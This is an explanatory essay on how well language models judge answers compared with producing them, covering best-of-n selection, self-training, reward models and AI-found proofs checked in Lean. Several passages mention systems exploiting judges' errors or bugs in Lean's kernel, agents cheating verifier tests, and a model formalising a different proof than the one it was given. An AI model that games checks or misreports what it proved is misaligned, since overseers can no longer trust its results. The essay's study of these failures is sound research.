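Developers often train a chatbot on another model's verdicts or on its own verdicts. This only helps if the judge can recognise good answers that the chatbot doesn't reliably give. Today's models usually recognise right answers more often than they produce them, but the difference depends heavily on the task and on who wrote the answers.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was right, the model accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose two friends remember different scores for a game, one of them correctly, and each asks the model to confirm theirs. It would confirm only the correct score 70% of the time and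 only the incorrect score 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would confirm both or neither.

These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Someone guessing at random would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, but would almost never get a basketball score right. The model's average of 84% on the yes-or-no questions is about two thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score, which is still better than 50%. The result also depends on which wrong answers the model sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

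To see where the difference comes from, they taught eight smaller models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and after further training on unrelated facts they lost recall faster than recognition. When the training text changed an answer, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 show traces of the same problem with music charts. Both models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given chart position if it held that position a week earlier or later.

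Letting the models reason for longer hardly improved their recall or their overall accuracy as judges. A model can only recall a basketball score, not calculate it, so this kind of gap has little to do with P versus NP. Davidson and colleagues contrast it with a "computational" gap, on problems where they say finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. For NP problems that overstates what is known, because proving it would mean proving P ≠ NP.

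### Measuring the gap

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models both to answer questions and to judge whether an answer had flaws. To test whether a model's judgement added anything, they had it write two answers and kept the one it judged better. The chosen answers were better on average than single answers on summarising, adding, alphabetising, reading comprehension and 3-SAT, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Saunders and colleagues compared this to the relationship between P and NP, but warned that judging isn't always easier. To evaluate a plan for solving climate change, for example, someone might have to answer hard economic questions first.

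Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a general definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f, such as the share that are correct. A judge g scores the answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is then

> gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

A model can also judge its own answers. If 60% of its answers are correct, and 70% of those it keeps after judging are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this improvement by the largest possible improvement, here 40 points, which gives 25%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results.

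Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had learned to predict text but had no further training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models that reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because larger models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room to improve, and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator.

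On trivia questions, the gap nearly vanished. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point. On 4 × 4 sudoku, checking helped a great deal, but only in models large enough to do it. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from judging its own solutions, while the version with 72 billion parameters improved from 9% to 26%.

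### Judging one's own mistakes

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on facts, while Davidson and colleagues found a large one. The two studies used different models and questions, but the results probably also differ because the models judged different kinds of answers. GPT 5.4 judged scores that the researchers supplied, whereas the Qwen models judged their own answers. A model that wrongly remembers a battle as happening in 1643 will probably give that date and then accept it, but it could more easily reject a different wrong date.

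*Verification Mirage* (2026) measures this effect with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and all six were more likely to accept their own than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

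Unlike the verifier in the definition of NP, a language model that judges its own work may repeat the mistake that led to the wrong answer. In one example from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four. A model checking a solution quoted this condition word for word but approved a calculation that included $4 for every mowing.

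### Producing without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI models can produce expert work without the understanding a person would need. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. Each task had two versions, one that required writing a response and one that required picking the right response from a list. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at writing and worse at picking.

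This finding compares the models with people, who might be expected to pick well if they can write well. It doesn't mean that the models produced better than they judged. In the tests with images, the models were more accurate at picking than at producing, though people were better still at picking. Accuracy at picking also depended heavily on the wrong answers offered. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

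Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found a more direct failure. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. A short program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once. GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems on its first attempt. When it judged its own attempts and revised any it rejected, up to 15 times, its success rate fell to 2%.

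The reason was that GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring. In a separate test of its judgement, it accepted five of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 incorrect ones. A colouring it accepted was therefore slightly less likely to be right than one it rejected. When a reliable program did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved about 40% of the problems within 15 attempts. It did about as well starting afresh each time as it did with feedback on its mistakes.

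### Why an easy check can be hard for a model

These failures don't contradict complexity theory. A problem is in NP if a fast verifier exists for it, whether or not a particular language model runs that verifier. The model runs whatever procedure training has produced, which could be a careful check of every connection or a rough judgement of whether the answer resembles correct answers in the training data.

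Stechly and colleagues argue that a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a model that works by something like retrieval. Their best evidence comes from two versions of a planning problem about stacking blocks. Both have the same rules, but the second replaces the familiar names of the actions with unrelated words such as "succumb". A plan-checking program would treat the two versions identically, but GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans in the first and 97% in the second. With the familiar names, however, judging its own plans raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% to 55%.

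The 3-SAT results from 2022 also suggest that the models weren't checking answers as a program would. A program rejects an assignment when it finds a clause that the assignment violates. The models Saunders and colleagues trained were better at telling good assignments from bad ones than at naming a violated clause. The models may have found such clauses without being able to report them, or they may have relied on other clues.

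Complexity theory also makes no prediction about 4 × 4 sudoku. Only 288 completed grids exist, so a model could memorise them all and use them both to solve puzzles and to check solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of mathematics marking in training but little sudoku checking, which would explain why smaller models could judge the mathematics better.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one could write a program to check a colouring. But for many practical tasks, nobody has specified exactly what the program should check. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests 19 models on writing programs to check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. Depending on the model that wrote them, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one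 group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to cheat but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. The programs may reject valid solutions because an agent can complete many tasks in several ways, and a program that expects one of them will reject the others. The definition of NP avoids this difficulty because it takes the verifier as given.

### Many tries and a perfect judge

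The simplest way to turn judgement into ability is to produce many answers and keep the one that the judge prefers. This is called best-of-n selection. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is correct is about 87%. A perfect judge would always pick out a correct answer if there was one, so using one to choose among the 100 attempts would raise the success rate from 2% to about 87%.

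But attempts by the same model aren't independent. In an extreme case, a model that always solved the same 2% of problems and never solved the rest would also succeed 2% of the time, but 100 attempts would be no better than one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes something close to this on an official 77-question law school admission test. Leading models tended to repeat their few mistakes in all five attempts, and taking the most common answer didn't change the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,037 other questions, though, the same method corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 mistakes, so some errors vary from one attempt to the next.

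A judge can also improve accuracy less when the model is already very good. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports results for three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on a set of school mathematics problems. The most common of four answers was right 97% of the time, and at least one of the four was right 99% of the time. A perfect judge could therefore have raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

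Even a perfect judge isn't enough when the generator almost never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 for a success rate of 2% but about 10³⁰ for guessing a particular 100-bit string. Best-of-n selection, in which the judge picks the best of n attempts, therefore works only if the generator has a realistic chance of producing a good answer within n attempts.

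### Imperfect judges

Now suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It sounds reliable, but wrong answers are so much more common that most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Out of 10,000 attempts with a 2% success rate:

| | Attempts | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 190 |
| Wrong | 9,800 | 490 |

The first accepted answer is therefore right only about 28% of the time, however many attempts the model can make. To raise this to 90%, the judge would have to accept only about 0.2% of wrong answers. Rejecting right answers does much less harm. If a judge accepted half of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones, about 91% of the answers it accepted would be right. When success is rare, a strict judge is therefore much more useful than a lenient one, provided the model can make the extra attempts.

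Experiments with recent models also show how much the judge matters. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the small model Qwen3.5-9B 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A randomly chosen attempt succeeded 42% of the time. Letting the model choose among its own attempts raised this to 54%, and letting the stronger model GLM-5.2 choose raised it to 65%. The reported results imply that a perfect judge would have reached about 85%. So the small model's judgement of its own work was useful but missed most of the possible improvement.

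For answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much a judge gains by choosing among several answers. The formula assumes that the answers' true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected gain over an average answer is then ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve. The best of 100 answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 would gain about 1.25, roughly what a perfect judge would gain from six answers. The formula also assumes that the correlation holds even for the highest scores, which fails if the search finds answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

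### Combining weak judges

Several weak judges can make a strong one if they make different mistakes. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right, and each judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the judges' mistakes are independent, about 28% of the answers accepted by one judge are right, rising to 88% with two judges and 99% with three.

Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the gains are smaller. Song and colleagues had each model judge answers in three ways and kept only the answers that passed all three. For the largest Qwen-2 model, this improved accuracy on mathematics by 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 points for the best single method.

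Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, got much more from combining different models. They use "gap" in a different sense from Song and colleagues. For them, it is the difference between how often at least one answer is right and how often the judge selects a right one, so a better judge makes the gap smaller. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. These were the results, averaged over the four sets:

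| How they chose the answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Simple average of ten leading judges' scores | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weighted combination of judges | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Averaging the judges' scores hardly helped, because bad judges counted as much as good ones. The weighted combination gave more influence to the more accurate of the 33 judges. But measuring their accuracy directly would have required a large set of questions with known answers, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

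They estimated it mainly from how often the judges agreed with one another. Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. If each judge does better than chance, is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and errs independently of the others, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 65% for C. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a more general version of this method, which allows a judge to be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. They needed correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

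Judges that share a bias will agree often, so the method will make them look more accurate than they are. The 91.9% for a perfect judge also needs caution, because three of the four sets are multiple choice, and a model that makes 100 attempts at such a question may pick the right option without knowing why it is right. Still, the first answer was right only 68% of the time, and the combined judges achieved most of the possible improvement.

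### Training on one's own verdicts

Best-of-n selection takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce many answers to each question. To avoid this, developers can train the model on the answers its judge accepted, so that it gives similar answers on the first attempt. If the model is also the judge, it can in principle improve without outside help, and then repeat the process.

The earlier example shows why this might work and why it might stop working. Suppose a model with a 2% success rate trains on the answers its judge accepted until it produces those answers in the same proportions. It will then be right 28% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a second round will bring the model to 88% and a third to 99%. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round will filter out nothing, and the model will stay at 28%.

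In practice, the improvement soon stops. Song and colleagues repeated the process with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Some of the early improvement came from learning to write answers in the required format rather than from better mathematics. As the answers became less varied, the chance of getting at least one right rose when the models made a few attempts but fell when they made many. The models had apparently lost some rare right answers that they couldn't recognise, and settled on wrong ones.

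More recent methods try to make better use of a model's judgement. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs no outside labels and improved several small models by about two to four points. On one set of problems, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 21.4% to 25.5%. Training the same model on its most common answers lowered its accuracy to 20.2%.

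Another approach is to train the judgement itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model answers problems with known solutions, then judges whether its answers are right. It earns a reward when its verdict is correct. Practice at judging also made the model better at solving problems. The training requires known solutions, so the model isn't improving entirely by itself.

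### Why reinforcement learning might help

Companies commonly use people's preferences between pairs of answers to improve a language model. One method directly trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Another first trains a reward model on the preferences to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. The two-stage method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the preferences.

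Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods should give the same result under idealised conditions. They then compared the methods on summarising internet posts, starting from the same model. In the two-stage method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The two-stage method did clearly better, although both methods used the same human preferences and no other human input.

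Swamy and colleagues think this happens because a good judge is simpler than a good writer, and so takes fewer examples to learn. In a maze, for example, recognising a successful route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among writers that do well under simple rules. The direct method has to search among all possible writers with the same limited data.

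If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the two-stage method improved the results by only about one percentage point. In the second, full summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge has to know the reference to apply this rule, and a writer who knows the reference can copy it. The two-stage method gave no improvement in this experiment.

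Both results fit the explanation, though they come from fairly small models on one kind of task, and changing the task may have changed other things too. Swamy and colleagues connect their idea with P versus NP, but they use "simpler" in a different sense. They are mainly concerned with how many examples it takes to learn a judge, while P versus NP is about how long it takes to find an answer once the judge is known, so a problem could be easy in one sense and hard in the other.

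### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei has made a much broader claim about the importance of judging. In the blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The post predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify in the relevant sense:

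1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a partly successful attempt scores higher than a useless one.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by proposing solutions and testing them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can sometimes make checking easier in advance, for example by writing a good set of tests for a program.

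*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also requires that a check remain reliable when a generator is trained to pass it, which the five properties leave out. GPT-4o mini's grades did not remain reliable when Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them.

Training can fail to teach a model a task even when the answers are easy to check reliably. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model trained on several kinds of puzzle with easily checked answers. On one kind of arithmetic puzzle, a search program solved 71% and the trained model solved 5%. When the model had to write out the search step by step, it often got stuck repeating an attempt it had already made. A stronger model might learn to search properly, or could run a search program instead.

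Ciphers are a more serious problem for the law. Checking whether a key decrypts a message takes almost no time, and the answer is indisputable, so breaking a good cipher has the first four properties. But the cipher's designers remove the fifth by making a key with one wrong digit look as useless as a random one. Wei suggests that a task without partial credit can still provide a gradual signal if the developer averages the results over many problems. That doesn't help if every attempt at every problem fails. If one-way functions exist, some tasks have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast machine can find, however it was trained. We could exclude these tasks from the law by counting them as impossible to solve, but then we couldn't use it to predict which tasks AI will be able to do.

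## What happens when a machine's work can be checked perfectly?

Mathematics comes closer than any other real work to the setting of P versus NP. In a formal language, each line of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof without judging how good it is. In 2026, AI systems wrote many such proofs, including one for a problem that had been open since 1859.

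### Proof search as an NP problem

The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most n symbols?", which is close to the one in Gödel's letter, belongs to NP because the proof is the witness and a proof checker is the verifier. The input has to contain n written as a row of n marks. If it contained 1,000,000 in ordinary digits, a million-symbol proof would be far too long to count as a short witness for an input with a seven-digit number. The checker also has to run in polynomial time. In some formal languages a short line can require an enormous calculation, so the question should cover only proofs that the checker accepts within a number of steps polynomial in n.

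Deciding whether a statement has a short proof is also NP-complete. A logical formula F can be turned into the statement "some assignment makes F true". If F has a solution, the statement has a short proof, which names the assignment and checks each clause. If F has no solution, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve SAT quickly, and a fast method for SAT would find short proofs in every branch of mathematics.

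### Lean as the verifier

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. A person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, and the kernel checks only the finished steps. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, says that producing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems can now do that work too.

Checking takes little computing time even when a proof is very large. The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which fills about 62 billion bytes when exported for checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads, or about three and a half hours of single-thread time. Another checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. A third initially failed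 to check five of the proof's 175,187 files because they required calculations that exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

The verifier in the definition of NP never accepts a false claim, but Lean's kernel is software, and in August 2026 its developers published two post-mortems on bugs in it. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. As with a flawed reward model, an AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this unless told to.

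The developers' main defence is to run several independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent with set theory. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent and on the correctness of Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. Still, con-leche is a far better verifier than any of the judges developers use for essays or medical answers.

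### What AI systems proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it doesn't. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds within a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in parallel and exchanging messages. They had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, which would be about a century of agent time if all 10,000 had worked throughout. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

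GPT-6 Astra turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean only afterwards, which took another 17 hours. So for those 88 hours the agents seem to have relied mostly on their own judgement of which ideas were sound. They also had help from OpenAI's researchers, who asked some groups to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove the opposite, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. Gasarch cites press reports that put the cost at around $15 million. The problem carries a $1 million prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim.

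On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average attempt used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims.

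OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents errors, because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error was more likely than not to turn up among those even if Lean made no difference.

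The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. Williams writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to the summary in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

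Any proof that a sound proof checker accepts is correct, even if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts. When success is that rare, an imperfect judge may accept mostly wrong answers. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that reliable checking also makes mathematics well suited to training by trial and error, unlike creative writing or ethics.

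### Optiland

Fortnow recalls that when the Clay Institute announced its $1 million prizes in 2000, computer scientists joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because the winner could use it to solve the other six problems. AI systems have now settled two of those six, although nobody has proved P = NP.

Fortnow counts results like these as progress towards Optiland, a world with the benefits of P = NP where encryption still works. In 2022, his "dream task" was to give an AI system one of his own research papers and have it fill in the details and verify the proof, which he thought was a long way off. He now admits that he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves in less than five years.

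Optiland can't include a machine that finds every short proof, however. Every true statement of the form "this 617-digit number has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than k" has a short proof, which names the divisor and carries out the division. A machine that never missed a short proof could settle any such statement, which is enough to factor the numbers that protect real communications. So if encryption survives, some theorems have short proofs that no available machine can find. Optiland would get the benefits of P = NP only because the theorems mathematicians care about are easier to prove than the ones cryptographers pick.

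If P equalled NP, a failed search would rule out any proof of reasonable length, as Gödel pointed out. The failures of OpenAI's model don't rule out such proofs for the 3,600 or so problems that remained after October. Some of the conjectures may be false, some may have only very long proofs, and some may have a five-page proof that the model missed in its three hours.

More time wouldn't necessarily help to tell these cases apart. Gasarch thinks ten years of failure by AI probably wouldn't show that known techniques can't solve a problem, because AI systems may never make every connection between the different parts of mathematics, and companies may lose interest and stop trying. P versus NP itself is one of the problems AI has failed to solve. In September OpenAI set its model to work on all the open Millennium problems, but it soon moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes.

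### Five pages that everyone missed

One of OpenAI's October results rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to an extension of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had been trying to rule them out for decades. The model's proof was eight pages long. Mathematicians soon shortened it to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford then produced a five-page version.

As 新智元 reports, the Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman responded on 18 October that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. An expert can check five pages in a few hours, but generations of experts had failed to write them. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that what is obvious always depends on the mathematician, and that many open problems had turned out to be obvious to AI.

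Lichtman's observation fits P = NP about as well as it fits P ≠ NP. If a fast algorithm for finding proofs exists but nobody has discovered it, mathematicians will overlook short proofs just as they do now. A machine then found the proof, which is also awkward for the argument. P ≠ NP is a claim about every possible algorithm, and a proof's late discovery is evidence about the people who had been looking for it.

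Batson's reply is right about this, but it doesn't support P = NP either. P = NP would mean that a single fast program could find *every* short proof, if "fast" means taking a polynomial number of steps. The model behind the October results solved perhaps one problem in eleven, and nobody knows how many short proofs it missed.

Solving particular problems, or failing to solve them, does not show how the difficulty grows with length. Suppose a machine finds a proof of a million symbols in 10¹⁸ steps. This fits a running time of n³, but also an exponential one of 2^(n/16,725). A proof of ten million symbols would take 10²¹ steps under the first formula and about 10¹⁸⁰ under the second. Results for several lengths would narrow the possibilities for one program on one kind of theorem, but P versus NP concerns the hardest statements of every length and the best possible program, so solving another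 thousand conjectures would not settle it.

The results do provide evidence about typical difficulty, which may matter more in practice. This year, a good number of famous conjectures turned out to have proofs that a feasible search could find. Before then, it was reasonable to think these conjectures were still open because their proofs were beyond any such search.

### Which theorem did Lean check?

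Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Gasarch considers this a bigger problem than bugs in Lean.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, and Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. The dangerous mistakes make a statement true and easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number N there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Someone might carelessly write that beyond every N there is a number p such that *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any p that isn't prime satisfies this, so Lean would accept a proof of a few lines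 that does nothing to help prove the conjecture.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is short enough for people to check. In ordinary notation it reads:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is Riemann's zeta function. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, long before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers had accepted every step.

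Other statements are much harder to inspect. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the objects on the list, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. It argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works. This makes sense, because a wrong entry would usually leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But the proof might not reveal a definition that was too broad, because a broader list is easier to complete.

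A paper that "comes with Lean code" may not have a formal version of its main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the main result was formalised, but readers could easily assume it was.

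When Gasarch told his mother about these results, she asked whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it works. Lean could check a theorem about a formal description of an answering machine, but someone would still have to find out whether the description matched her machine.

### Which proof did Lean check?

Even when the theorem is the right one, the formal proof may differ from the written proof that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) tested this with a deliberately wrong argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).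 Lean accepted that proof, even though the argument it was supposed to formalise was wrong.

This is a natural result of searching for a witness. The AI system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof. If the original argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. At another, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

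Requiring one more derivative doesn't affect the final theorem, because the functions in the first example have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who wanted to reuse the sharper bound elsewhere would have to check the paper's own argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. That seems right, although nobody needs to wait for that review to learn whether the equations can break down.

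### Proofs that nobody can read

A proof can be correct, match its intended statement, and still explain nothing to anyone. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, a person would need more than 14 years to read it, while the fastest checker took just over three minutes to check the Lean version.

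Impagliazzo had the same trouble with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), he described the first version OpenAI sent as completely unreadable. Although Lean had already verified the result, Impagliazzo and other complexity theorists rewrote the argument before OpenAI published it, and the team planned a working group to produce a version people could follow from beginning to end.

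A proof that nobody understands answers the question but teaches mathematicians little. The mathematician Terence Tao told the newspaper that the effort of solving a problem is often instructive, and compared AI solutions to machines that lift weights for you at the gym. The loss may be temporary in some cases. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening versions eventually, and this happened quickly for the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. AI can also help. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one of the October proofs and got one.

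P = NP would make it easy to find the shortest formal proof. A machine could check whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof half as long as the present one, then keep halving the range, and about 36 checks would settle the minimum length. Nobody knows whether the theorem needs 17 million lines or a few thousand. But the shortest proof might be a dense trick that taught people no more than the long one. A program can search for a short proof because it can count symbols, but nobody has written a program that reliably recognises a good explanation.

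## Is checking still easier outside NP?

P ≠ NP is a conjecture about NP, which contains only problems whose solutions a fast program can check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing, and is sometimes impossible. The conjecture therefore doesn't mean that checking work is easier than producing it in general, though people often read it that way.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with programs that halt. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop. But no algorithm, however slow, can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis will run forever, but nobody could prove this until Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

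### Asking for something easier to check

Christiano replied that a judge doesn't have to be able to judge every case. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, while judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. But the judge can ask for more sand instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt.

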